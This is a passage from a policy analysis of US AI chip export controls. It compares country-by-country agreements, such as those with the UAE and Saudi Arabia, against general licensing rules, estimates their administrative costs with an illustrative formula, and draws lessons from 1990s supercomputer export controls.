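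A private Emirati university or start-up therefore still needs a licence for its chips unless it is on the list. It can apply to BIS to join it, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting other officials. This requires one approval rather than one for every order, but BIS has to investigate each applicant.

The approvals of G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027, and the two companies must reapply to keep their status unless they have become American by then. G42's executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited by TNW. A temporary approval gives Washington more influence over G42, but it also makes it risky for G42 to commit to data centres that take several years to fill with chips.

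Just Security pointed out that when BIS dropped the individual licences, it also dropped the licence conditions that had limited Chinese companies' remote access to Emirati data centres. The general limit in the November 2026 rule has since covered the risk that this special arrangement left open.

By late October 2026, it was still unclear how much of the Abu Dhabi campus was ready. The first 200 MW were due in 2026, but in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), The National could not establish how far construction had progressed. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described that phase as almost finished. The Emirates was also revising the rest of the plan because of the war, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

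No one has published the number of chips delivered. The first 200 MW would need about 100,000 chips at the Middle East Institute's rate, or 70,000 at Just Security's. Either figure is at least twice what G42 could buy under its November 2025 approval, so the July rule removed an obstacle. But there is no sign that deliveries have come close to 500,000 a year.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's agreement was part of a much larger economic package, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025) announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the Emirati deal. Humain, a new AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, planned to install up to 500 MW of Nvidia systems over five years, beginning with 18,000 GB300s in 2026. It also planned to install up to 500 MW of AMD equipment. According to Tom's Hardware, the eventual licences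 reportedly required dollar-for-dollar investment, as in the Emirates.

Humain received its approval on the same day as G42, for the same number of chips. Just Security reports that at least some had arrived by December 2025. Saudi Arabia therefore waited about six months from announcement to licence and seven months to first delivery. Delivery took only weeks after the licence, compared with almost six months for G42, though Humain's first delivery may have been small.

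The approved volume was well below Humain's stated ambition of 600,000 chips over three years. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company expanded its plans with Nvidia to about 27,000 chips, with roughly 6,000 due by the end of the year and the rest from mid-2027. More than half of the planned capacity is for an unnamed American client.

The gap is due to financing as well as licensing. Humain wants to sign up customers before it builds, so that it can use their contracts to raise money. The large numbers in such announcements are therefore a poor guide to how many chips a country will buy, even if Washington approves every request.

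In July 2026, BIS gave the United Arab Emirates special treatment that Saudi Arabia has not received. Just Security predicts that Saudi Arabia, other Gulf states and Israel will ask for the same treatment. Each request that BIS grants would make later requests harder to refuse.

### Which other agreements have binding terms on chips?

Many agreements mention AI or chips, but few authorise exports. In practice, an agreement authorises exports if an exporter could rely on it to ship a particular number of chips or supply a particular buyer.

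The joint statement on trade that the United States and the European Union issued in August 2025 resembles the Gulf deals in that it includes a volume of chips and security conditions, but neither side bound itself to them. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with US ones. The United States said it would try to facilitate the exports once those requirements were in place.

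Technology partnerships are usually vaguer. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026) describes the AI Opportunity Partnership with India as focused on digital infrastructure and "pro-innovation regulation", and a framework agreement with Japan as partly about critical materials for AI. It also discusses the American AI Export Program, which offers foreign buyers financing and technical help. That could make American systems more affordable, but buyers who need a licence would still have to get one.

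Joint declarations are even further from a licence. In June 2026 the Emirates joined 35 countries in a Joint Statement on AI Opportunities. *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit*, from the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the statement as a commitment to a trusted and inclusive AI ecosystem. Pax Silica is a US-led coalition on AI supply chains. Membership may help a government in later negotiations, but it doesn't entitle anyone to chips.

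| Arrangement | Terms on chips | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 agreement, 2024 | Security and customer checks | Binds the two companies |
| US–Emirati agreement, May 2025 | Security and investment, with a reported volume | Does not authorise shipments |
| Approvals for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s each | Authorises shipments, on conditions |
| BIS rule on the Emirates, July 2026 | No licence for approved recipients | Authorises shipments until BIS changes it or an approval expires |
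| US–EU statement, August 2025 | $40 billion of purchases, security requirements | Intent only |
| Joint Statement on AI Opportunities, June 2026 | None specified | Intent only |

The US government granted every permission in the table on its own, through a licence or a rule. Negotiations may have persuaded it to do so, but it can withdraw a permission without the other country's consent.

### The March 2026 draft

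In early 2026 the Commerce Department considered turning the Gulf approach into a general rule. In late February it sent a draft to the White House office that reviews regulations, and details reached the press in March. The draft would have set conditions based on the number of chips, counted in GB300s.

- Up to 1,000 chips: the exporter would get a quick review.
- Above 1,000 chips: the exporter would need preliminary clearance before applying for a licence. The buyer would have to disclose its business activities and allow US officials to inspect its site.
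- 200,000 chips or more, owned by one organisation in one country: the buyer's government would have to negotiate with Washington and give security assurances. The operator would also have to invest in American AI infrastructure.

This version comes from Tom's Hardware. Other press accounts also include a threshold of 100,000 chips. The accounts are compatible if that threshold divided the middle band and officials asked for more as projects grew.

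There is a similar difference over small orders. *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, said that even installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence. An exporter could avoid the licence requirement by monitoring the chips, if the buyer accepted software that prevented it from linking them into a larger cluster. This fits with a quick review for other small orders, so the draft would have made small orders easier than large ones without exempting them automatically.

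The bands were generous in some respects. A thousand GB300s are about 2,500 H100-equivalents, more than the AI Diffusion Rule's yearly licence-free allowance. The top band started at 200,000 chips, which would need around 400 MW of power, so only a few projects in the world would have triggered talks between governments. G42's and Humain's first 35,000 chips would have fallen in the middle band.

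The investment requirement attracted the most criticism. Tom's Hardware argued that it would effectively double costs for foreign operators, because they would have to match each dollar they spent at home with one in the United States. They would need twice the capital, but the American investment would buy a stake in a data centre, which could earn a return. The cost of the requirement would be the difference between that return and what they could have earned elsewhere. The requirement might still have been prohibitive for a small company that could not borrow enough for two data centres.

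The draft disappeared from the government's tracking system in March without an official explanation. A US official told Reuters that it had never got past an early stage. Tom's Hardware suspected a disagreement about how to balance security against wider sales of American technology, which is plausible given the disputes over the Gulf licences. The Commerce Department had also publicly promised not to repeat the AI Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome", and a draft that could require licences for fewer than 1,000 chips could be criticised for the same reason.

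The final rule of November 2026 did not adopt the size bands or the general investment requirement.

### Why negotiate with each country separately?

Supporters of country agreements argue that risks differ too much between countries for one set of terms. The Emirates has plentiful energy and capital, a government that can build quickly, and close business ties with China. A condition that makes sense there, such as removing Huawei equipment or letting US officials monitor a data centre, might be pointless in Switzerland. Negotiators can also adjust the terms as they learn more about a buyer. The Emirati company G42 first changed its suppliers, then accepted monitoring, and is now considering American ownership.

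The second argument is that separate agreements give Washington leverage. If a country wants chips badly enough, Washington can ask for things that a general rule would not normally deliver, such as investment in American data centres. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, emphasised in May 2025 that American companies would operate the Emirati data centres and sell cloud services throughout the region. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that the policy "boxes China out of the Middle East" and that the Biden administration's policy had pushed countries towards China. The Middle East Institute adds that the first approvals, though small, created a legal mechanism for much larger sales.

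G42's concessions are good evidence that the United States has leverage. But they began in 2024, when the Biden administration was still licensing chips under general rules. The leverage comes from the licence requirement, because a country that could buy chips freely would have little reason to offer anything in return. Country agreements therefore depend on a fairly strict rule to make exceptions to.

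Washington may not have used its leverage well. Before Trump's visit to the Gulf, US officials had at one point planned to approve about 100,000 chips a year for the Emirates. Some officials thought the United States got too little in return for raising that number to 500,000, especially on China. Huawei was offering potential Emirati customers only a few thousand older chips, so the Emirates had no comparable alternative and the United States could probably have asked for more. Just Security makes the same criticism of the July 2026 rule, noting that the Emirates appeared to make no new security commitments in return.

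Separate negotiations also bring in matters that have little to do with chips. The Emirates gained its better status after carrying out dozens of airstrikes against Iran, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. An American official said the strikes had shown that the country was a reliable ally. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that they did not show that the Emirates could keep a data centre secure.

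The same report describes a possible conflict of interest. Four days before Trump's 2025 inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. The White House denies any conflict, and no investigation has found wrongdoing. But when officials set terms for one buyer at a time, outsiders have more trouble telling why that buyer got them than when the same published limits apply to everyone.

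A third argument is that agreements spare countries that buy few chips the burden of complying. If Washington negotiates only with countries that want hundreds of thousands of chips, a Swiss university that wants 100 has no forms to fill in, and the Swiss government doesn't have to negotiate. US agencies would also conduct fewer talks, although critics doubt that they could manage even a moderate number.

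This argument works only where countries without an agreement can buy chips freely. Swiss buyers can, but most buyers in Malaysia and the other countries BIS added in November 2026 cannot. A Malaysian university is too small a buyer to negotiate for itself, and its government may have to offer concessions on behalf of much larger buyers before the university can order chips more easily.

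## Which approach costs more to administer?

Separate agreements with dozens of countries would probably take officials more time than one general rule, but agreements with only a few countries might take less. No government has published the cost of either approach, so the comparison depends on rough arithmetic and on how well BIS handles its existing licences.

### The argument that agreements would overwhelm officials

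Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) made the central argument against relying on country agreements in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published the article five days before BIS announced it would not enforce the rule.

One option is to require licences for AI chips going to every country, then relax the requirement for governments that make concessions, such as lowering tariffs or doing less business with China. US officials would face dozens of negotiations and thousands of licence decisions at once, more than the government has the staff to handle. They might then give away valuable technology for very little, or accidentally stop AI chip exports because they couldn't process the applications.

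Negotiating agreements and processing licences would each make the other more burdensome. Until a country had its agreement, its buyers would need individual licences, and officials would have no general policy to follow in deciding them. Talks are also slow. The Biden administration took months to help broker one deal between Microsoft and G42.

This argument holds only if every country needs a licence. If Washington let most countries buy freely and negotiated only with those it worried about, few governments would be waiting for a deal. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy don't object to a few deals. For example, they want Washington to negotiate hard with the Gulf states.

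Even a few agreements need staff after they are signed. In *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*, Jeffrey Bean points out that the Commerce Department and its foreign partners have to enforce the terms as well as negotiate them, and that American companies still bear significant compliance costs.

### How four departments review an application

BIS shares the review of licences with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a report from another Washington think tank, sets out the timetable:

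1. BIS has nine days to check an application and, if necessary, refer it to the other departments.
2. Each of those departments has 30 days to make a recommendation.
3. If the departments disagree, the case goes to a body called the Operating Committee, then to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, and in theory to the president.
4. BIS must settle the application or refer it to the president within 90 days of receiving it. The clock stops only in a few circumstances, such as when BIS is waiting for the applicant to answer a question.

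Some disputes arise because reviewers want more information, and have little to do with how risky an export is. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that reviewers sometimes recommended denial because a formal dispute would get them that information. BIS processes applications in one computer system, sends them to the other departments through another, and keeps many of its background reports on foreign buyers in a third, which only a limited number of Defense and Energy officials can open.

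The departments also disagree about licence conditions. Defense officials identified seven licences where they said BIS had removed conditions agreed by the Operating Committee. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases and said the conditions were repetitive or irrelevant.

Country agreements still require this process if they leave the details to individual licences, as the Gulf agreements did at first. They may also give the four departments more conditions to argue about.

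### A simple cost formula

The cost of a general rule is the work of drafting it plus the work of reviewing licences. The cost of agreements is the work of negotiating and maintaining each one, plus reviewing the licences that remain. If both approaches cover the same countries, then

General rule = D + n × a × c

Agreements = n × (N + U) + n × b × c

The table defines each symbol and gives an assumed, illustrative value for a three-year period. A staff-day is one official's work for one day.

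| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of countries | 5, 20 or 100 |
| D | Drafting the general rule | 5,000 staff-days |
| N | Negotiating one agreement | 500 staff-days |
| U | Maintaining one agreement | 300 staff-days |
| a | Licence applications per country under the general rule | 60 |
| b | Licence applications per country under an agreement | 30 |
| c | Reviewing one application, in all departments | 5 staff-days |

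Public figures allow a rough check on only one of these values, the time per application. BIS processed 37,943 applications in the 2023 fiscal year and had about 218 posts in the division that handles them. If the staff in those posts had done nothing else for 250 working days, they would have averaged 1.4 days on each application. The example assumes five days because AI chips are harder to assess than most goods and up to three other departments take part.

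With five countries, the general rule takes 5,000 + 5 × 60 × 5 = 6,500 staff-days. Agreements take 5 × 800 + 5 × 30 × 5 = 4,750 staff-days.

| Countries | General rule (staff-days) | Agreements (staff-days) | Less work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6,500 | 4,750 | Agreements |
| 20 | 11,000 | 19,000 | General rule |
| 100 | 35,000 | 95,000 | General rule |

A general rule takes less staff time than country-by-country agreements if it covers eight or more countries. Drafting the rule takes 5,000 staff-days, but each country then adds 300, compared with 950 under agreements. The 650 staff-days saved per country offset the drafting time after 5,000 / 650, or about 7.7, countries.

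A hundred agreements would occupy about 127 full-time officials for three years, compared with 47 for the general rule. Some of the 127 would come from other departments, but the total is more than half the number of licensing and rule-writing posts at BIS. On these assumptions, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy are right that dozens of agreements would be more burdensome to administer than a single rule.

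The break-even point moves a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Agreements take less work for up to |
|---|---|
| None | 7 countries |
| Each negotiation takes 1,000 staff-days | 4 countries |
| Agreements don't reduce licence applications | 6 countries |
| A shared template takes 1,000 staff-days to write and cuts each negotiation to 150 | 13 countries |
| BIS has to write the general rule three times | 23 countries |

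Whether an agreement saves officials' time also depends on how many licence applications it avoids. An agreement that takes 800 staff-days saves time overall if it avoids more than 160 applications over three years, or about 53 a year, regardless of how many other countries have agreements. BIS expected its July 2026 rule for the Emirates to avoid about 50 applications a year, across many kinds of goods. A deal with one large buyer could therefore save roughly as much staff time as it takes, but a deal with a country that files five applications a year could not.

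A general rule applies to every country on the same day, while separate agreements would also leave some countries waiting, a delay that staff-days don't measure. Suppose Washington can hold five negotiations at once and each takes a year, which is about how long the Emirates waited between its announcement and the first confirmed delivery. Agreements with 20 countries would then take four years, and agreements with 100 would take 20 years.

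### Who does the work?

The formula includes only US officials' time. Sellers, buyers and foreign governments also have costs, which depend on the terms of the rule or agreements as well as on which approach is used.

| Group | General rule | Country agreements |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies | Draft and revise the rule, review licences | Negotiate and monitor each agreement, review the remaining licences |
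| Sellers | Learn one set of terms, but apply them to every covered country | Learn separate terms for each country, but file fewer applications for approved buyers |
| Buyers | Supply certificates or wait for licences, even in low-risk countries | Meet security or investment conditions, or wait for their government to get a deal |
| Foreign governments | Do little unless they want better terms | Negotiate, give assurances and police the chips |

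Monitoring continues for as long as the chips are useful. In the 2025 fiscal year, the Bureau of Industry and Security made 1,840 checks in 73 countries on how foreign buyers used controlled goods of all kinds, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. If each agreement had its own security conditions, inspectors would have to check different things in each country. The law firm Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* warns that separate deals could also fragment the controls and make diversion to China easier, which would mean more investigations.

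For sellers, waiting usually costs far more than paperwork. Suppose a company pays 8% a year to finance a $10 million order. If BIS takes 180 days instead of 38 to process the application, the extra wait costs about $311,000. Filling in the application costs about $19, by BIS's estimates.

In CSIS's survey of American technology companies, 76% of those that disclosed a figure had more than $10 million in exports held up by pending reviews. More than half of respondents said they had lost business because of delays, and 35% reported legal and consulting fees. Several hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out what had happened to an application. A small company may not be able to afford such lawyers under either approach.

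Small companies also have trouble with sudden changes. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, describe a September 2025 rule that extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to any foreign company they owned at least half of. It took effect on one day's notice and restricted tens of thousands more companies. Checking ownership was hardest for small and medium-sized exporters without a sophisticated compliance programme. BIS suspended the rule soon afterwards.

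Help from BIS could reduce these costs, but the evidence on whether companies get it is mixed. BIS reported answering 35,516 phone calls and emails in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly 5,000 more than the year before, though the increase could be a sign of more confusion. Only 8% of CSIS's respondents called the agency very responsive, and 38% called it unresponsive. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) also describes a Commerce Department that emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry, which adds to companies' compliance burden.

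### How long do licences take?

There are several measures of waiting times, and they differ widely.

| Period | What it covers | Result | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2023 | 37,943 applications for all kinds of goods | 38 days on average | CSIS |
| 2024 | Applications for all kinds of goods | 60 days on average | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| First half of 2025 | Chip-industry exports to allies such as Canada and Japan | 76 days on average | TTNews |
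| 2025 | About 30,500 applications for all kinds of goods | 62 days on average | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| January to March 2026 | Survey of technology exporters | 56% reported averages above 180 days | CSIS |
| July 2026 | Survey of companies that trade with China | 66% had applications pending for at least three months | Zheng |

The Semiconductor Industry Association collected the 76-day average from its members. The figure appeared in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by TTNews. A person familiar with BIS told Bloomberg that chips going to allies need a licence only if they could be used in missiles or if the buyer is on a US blacklist. If that is right, the average reflects unusually sensitive cases.

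CSIS received 31 substantive responses to the survey. Judging from the percentages, 27 companies answered the question about waiting times, and 15 of them reported averages above 180 days. Three industry associations distributed the survey, and companies with complaints had more reason to fill it in. Nearly all the respondents were large, and about two-thirds were in the chip industry.

CSIS's result is consistent with BIS's average of 62 days, because BIS counts applications and CSIS counted companies. Thousands of routine applications for other goods can keep the overall average low while chip companies wait for months. Companies that named China as a primary market also reported longer waits, with a median of 210 days compared with 135 for the others, although there were only seven others.

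A large backlog is less informative than a long wait. *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (Marine Link, August 2025), a Reuters report, described thousands of applications in limbo. But even in 2023, with 37,943 applications a year at 38 days each, BIS would have had about 4,000 in progress on an average day (37,943 × 38 / 365). The same calculation for 2025 gives about 5,200.

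None of these figures covers AI chips alone, so they measure how well the licensing system works in general, not how long a buyer in Malaysia will wait for an H100.

### Why have the waits grown?

The staff of BIS, which runs this system, fell by 101, or 19%, after 2024, according to TTNews. Nearly a fifth of the 218 employees in the licensing and rule-writing division had left by April 2026, including at least 15 licensing officers. Ten of its 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025.

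The division was busy even before these departures. GAO found that the division processed 53% more applications in 2023 than in 2013, while its number of posts went from 217 to 218 between 2013 and 2024. BIS had not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016.

Output fell almost exactly in proportion to staff. In 2023, BIS processed about 174 applications for each post in the division. With nearly a fifth of the staff gone, 30,500 applications also come to about 174 for each remaining person. This may be a coincidence, because people left gradually and some left after 2025.

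Companies also sent in 15% fewer applications in 2025 than in 2024, the person familiar with BIS told Bloomberg, while two other people said the number BIS processed fell by roughly 25%. If both figures are right and BIS processed as many applications as it received in 2024, it processed only about 88% as many as it received in 2025. The drop in applications explains part of the drop in processing, but it should have made waits shorter.

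Decisions by senior officials probably added to the delays. Bloomberg reported that licensing officers were told to suspend all processing shortly after the Trump administration took office, and that the pause lasted months. Jeffrey Kessler, who took over BIS in March 2025, reportedly insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. BIS handles more than a hundred a day, so even five minutes on each would fill a working day. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, often wanted the final say as well, according to several people.

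The person familiar with BIS called the account of Lutnick's involvement false and said that closer political control had not caused a backlog. But some companies told CSIS that BIS seemed to be holding applications for China at the last stage until the bureau's leaders decided on a policy. Hiring more licensing officers wouldn't shorten that kind of wait.

The official average review time rose by 24 days between 2023 and 2025, but 22 of those days had been added by 2024, before the pause, Kessler's arrival and the staff losses. These problems therefore seem to explain less of the increase than critics think. A 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 also slowed reviews. If reviews had stopped completely during the shutdown, it would have added roughly ten days to the year's average, so without it 2025 might have been faster than 2024.

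However, BIS averages only the applications it has finished. Suppose it completes nine out of ten in 40 days each and leaves the tenth pending for a year. It can report an average of 40 days, although the average for all ten is already above 72. In the July 2026 survey, Zheng found that 31% of companies had applications pending for one to two years. The average may therefore not yet include the slowest cases from 2025.

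The available figures can't separate the effects of staffing, the pause and personal review. Senator Elizabeth Warren requested some of the missing information in a letter to Lutnick and Kessler, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She asked how many applications BIS receives and how many it processes, and whether the committees that settle disputes still meet regularly.

Neither the AI Diffusion Rule nor country agreements can explain much of the delay. BIS never enforced the rule, and the Gulf agreements covered only two countries. Even the 800 extra submissions BIS expected from the rule would have been less than 3% of BIS's 2025 workload.

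The losses affect which approach BIS could manage now. Slow licensing is a problem for a general rule that produces many applications, and also for agreements that rely on licences. Agreements also need negotiators, and by April 2026 the BIS office for country-specific policy and work with allies was empty, according to Bloomberg. BIS got a 23% budget increase for fiscal year 2026, but most of the new money was for enforcement.

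### Do agreements have to cost so much?

Supporters of agreements can reply that Washington would never need a hundred of them. In its analysis of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that most of the world's AI compute was already in the United States and that American companies dominated the cloud market. Few foreign countries have buyers that want hundreds of thousands of chips. If Washington negotiated only with those countries, the number of agreements might stay below the break-even point.

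But the government still has to set terms for smaller buyers. If it lets them buy freely, it saves work by adopting a more lenient policy, with more risk of diversion. If it requires licences, it needs a general rule as well as the agreements with individual countries.

Washington could also reuse the same text for many countries. BIS worked with the US Trade Representative to put export control commitments into trade agreements with several countries, so some of the negotiating took place in existing trade talks. These commitments concern aligning with US controls and don't set the terms for buying AI chips.

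A template would lower the cost of each negotiation but remove much of the reason for negotiating separately, which is to fit the terms to each country. Identical agreements with 30 countries would work much like a general rule, but each country would still have to sign.

Another argument against a general rule is that it creates work where there is hardly any risk. In the 2023 fiscal year, BIS approved 85% of applications, denied 2%, and returned most of the rest without a decision. Reviewers therefore spent most of their time on exports they ended up allowing. Some of that time was useful, because they could add conditions or discourage a bad application. But the United States would probably have gained little from reviewing most sales to Switzerland.

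Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy favour country tiers, but they accept that keeping the AI Diffusion Rule unchanged would have created a lot of work for lawyers and compliance staff.

A simpler rule does not always cost less to administer. Timura and Toussaint expect BIS to publish less technical rules that may cover far more transactions. In the formula, such rules would lower the drafting cost but raise the number of licences.

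Drafting a general rule is also more than a one-time expense. Replacing the AI Diffusion Rule took 18 months and at least one abandoned draft. If BIS has to rewrite its general rule every year or so, country-by-country agreements look less expensive, unless officials have to renegotiate them just as often.

### Would a mixed design cost less?

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommend keeping country tiers and negotiating with a few important governments. Their changes to the AI Diffusion Rule would affect the workload in different ways:

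| Proposed change | Likely effect on the work |
|---|---|
| Add Israel, Switzerland, Iceland and the rest of the EU to the favoured group | Fewer licences |
| Let other countries know they can earn favoured status | More negotiations |
| Cut the licence-free allowance from about 1,700 H100s a year to 300, then double it each year for three years | More licences at first |
| Raise India's national cap | Less need for special approvals |
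| Drop the 7% limit on how much of its compute a large cloud company can put in one middle-tier country | Less tracking |

The lower allowance is meant to stop buyers from collecting large numbers of chips through shell companies. It would still leave room for most university research, because running 300 H100s all year would cost a group about $5 million at $2 per chip-hour. After three doublings, the allowance would be 2,400 H100s, more than the original.

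The earlier example can give a rough idea of the total effect. Suppose a general rule covers 100 countries and leads to 6,000 applications over three years. The five countries with the largest buyers account for 250 applications each, and the other 95 account for 50 each. An agreement with one of the five takes 800 staff-days and cuts that country's applications to 50. The proposed additions to the favoured group are 20 countries, none of them among the five.

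| Design | Staff-days over three years |
|---|---|
| General rule for all 100 countries | 35,000 |
| General rule, with agreements for the five largest buyers | 34,000 |
| General rule, with 20 low-risk countries exempt | 30,000 |
| General rule, with both changes | 29,000 |
| Both changes, and a lower allowance that adds a fifth to applications from the other 75 countries | 32,750 |

All of these designs take much less work than 100 separate agreements. Exempting low-risk countries saves five times as much work as making agreements with large buyers, but lowering the allowance adds back most of the work the two save together. Because agreements with large buyers save officials little time, the case for them depends mainly on the security terms or other concessions they bring.

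The table does not account for smugglers moving to the exempt countries. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that diversion shifted to South-East Asia after BIS imposed controls on the Gulf and Central Asia in 2023, and they predicted that further controls might push it to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America. Eighteen months later, BIS added Brazil to its list because of the risk of diversion. That fits their prediction, though it does not prove that smugglers had moved there. Exemptions would save less if BIS had to keep investigating new routes and revising the list.

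The November 2026 rule also has a mixed design, combining general licence requirements with an exemption for approved buyers in the Emirates. Officials don't have to review sales to most countries because companies do more of the checking. Holland & Knight expect a significant new compliance burden for chip designers, factories, exporters and data centre operators. A formula that counts only officials' time would leave out that burden, so moving work to companies would appear to reduce the total.

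The rule may also lead to more negotiations. Adding a country to the list takes US officials very little work, but it gives that country a reason to ask for better terms, as Singapore did.

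## What do earlier agreements and general rules show about the burden?

Earlier controls suggest that an agreement with one country saves officials little time if every sale still needs its own licence and security terms. The closest precedent for AI chips is the US control of supercomputer exports, which relied partly on separate arrangements in the 1980s and moved to country tiers in 1996. Licence applications then fell by nearly three-quarters. But the tiers also let companies ship much more powerful computers without a licence, so the drop doesn't show that a general rule takes less work than equally strict agreements.

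### Selling supercomputers one country at a time

In 1984, when American and Japanese companies were the main makers of supercomputers, their governments agreed to control exports jointly. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) describes how this worked for the first seven years. The two governments coordinated sales of about ten of the fastest models, which they listed by name. The United States published no rules. Commerce Department officials told the few manufacturers which computers counted as supercomputers and what safeguards each sale required, such as 24-hour surveillance, checks of the computer's activity records or limits on who could use it.

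This informal system avoided the work of drafting regulations, but manufacturers came to see the decisions as arbitrary. They also suspected that their Japanese competitors faced easier terms.

Sales to India needed agreements of their own. In 1987 the two governments signed one for a single Cray computer, worth about $20 million, and another setting guidelines for later computer exports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. India had asked for a two-processor model but settled for a single-processor one. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the computer went to a weather forecasting centre, where it stayed under direct US security until 1994.

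The next sale failed despite the guidelines. Cray built a $10 million computer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but US officials argued for two years over how to keep India from using it to design nuclear weapons and missiles, and India gave up in December 1992. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) reports that the computer was still in Cray's factory, where the company used it to test spare parts because no one else wanted its technology, by then 11 years old.

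India spent about the same sum on developing its own supercomputer, the Param. A Cray official complained that Washington had created a competitor. Gary Milhollin, who ran a research group opposed to the spread of nuclear weapons, thought the outcome showed the policy was right because it had forced India to do the work itself. Whoever was right, officials had spent two years on one computer for a country that already had an agreement. India was a difficult case because it had tested a nuclear device in 1974, but the countries with which Washington most wants special terms are often difficult cases too.

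The United States and Japan revised their own agreement between March and June 1991. They replaced the list of models with a threshold of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), a measure of computer speed that served much the same purpose as TPP does now. Each government got 30 days to review the other's licence applications. The safeguards depended on the buyer's country:

- The United States and Japan applied no controls to each other.
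- Major allies, such as Britain and France, faced minimal requirements.
- A larger group, including South Korea and Sweden, needed a safeguards plan.
- Some other countries also needed a certificate from the buyer's government.
- Restricted countries, such as Iran, had to meet every requirement and would usually be refused anyway.

The White House (1991) expected this to streamline exports to many trading partners. So an agreement between two suppliers had produced something close to a general rule for buyers everywhere else.

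### What changed with the 1996 tiers?

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted nearly every country into four tiers. The AI Diffusion Rule later used a similar system with three. GAO described the terms of the 1996 system in a 1998 report.

| Tier | Countries | Speed allowed without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, mostly in Western Europe, plus Japan, Canada and others | Any |
| 2 | 106, including South Korea, Brazil and Poland | Up to 10,000 MTOPS |
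| 3 | 50, including China, India, Israel and Russia | Up to 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| 4 | 7, including Iran and North Korea | Almost none |

The same report gives figures for the last full fiscal year before the change and the first full one after it:

| | 1995 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence applications | 459 | 125 |
| Approved | 395 | 42 |
| Denied | 1 | 6 |
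| Withdrawn without a decision | 63 | 77 |
| Fast computers exported | 301 | 3,330 |

Exporters shipped 11 times as many computers in 1997 as in 1995, with about a quarter of the export applications. These figures understate the increase in shipments because the 1997 figures leave out computers between 1,500 and 2,000 MTOPS, which the 1995 figures include.

Most of this saving probably came from the higher thresholds. Separate agreements with the same thresholds would have removed many of the same applications, although officials would have had to negotiate each one. GAO also cautioned that the change in controls might not explain the whole shift.

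Officials' total review time probably fell by a smaller percentage than the number of applications. The Commerce Department approved 86% of applications in 1995 but only 34% in 1997. The easy cases no longer needed a licence, so those that remained probably took longer on average. The earlier cost formula uses the same review time for every application, so it would overstate the savings from a looser rule.

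Some of the work also moved to exporters, who now had to decide whether a buyer in a tier 3 country was civilian or military. Officials and companies told GAO that exporters often lacked the information to do this, particularly in China. An IBM subsidiary paid an $8.5 million fine after 17 computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), who put the number at 16, report in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that Russia agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre only after two years of negotiations. Licence counts include neither exporters' checks on buyers nor negotiations like these.

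The November 2026 rule relies on exporters in a similar way, and they may still know less about a Chinese customer than US intelligence agencies do.

### Congress brings back some of the checks

Congress responded to the Russian case and a similar one in China with a law passed in November 1997. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in a tier 3 country. If no department objected within ten days, the exporter could ship it.

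GAO examined the first 13 months in a 1999 report. Exporters sent 938 notices that the departments reviewed or returned as incomplete:

| Result | Notices |
|---|---|
| Cleared without a licence | 828 |
| Returned as incomplete | 9 |
| Turned into a licence application | 101 |

Of the 101 applications, the Commerce Department approved 16 and denied six. It returned the other 79 without a decision, often because the exporter had not supplied more information in time or the customer had cancelled the order.

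Officials therefore received several times as many notices as they had licence applications in 1997, but most needed only a short review. Ten days was much shorter than exporters' usual wait for a licence. In 1993 the average wait was 31 days across all kinds of goods, and 49 days for applications that other departments reviewed. A 1995 order cut the maximum wait from 120 days to 90, according to a U.S. House of Representatives report.

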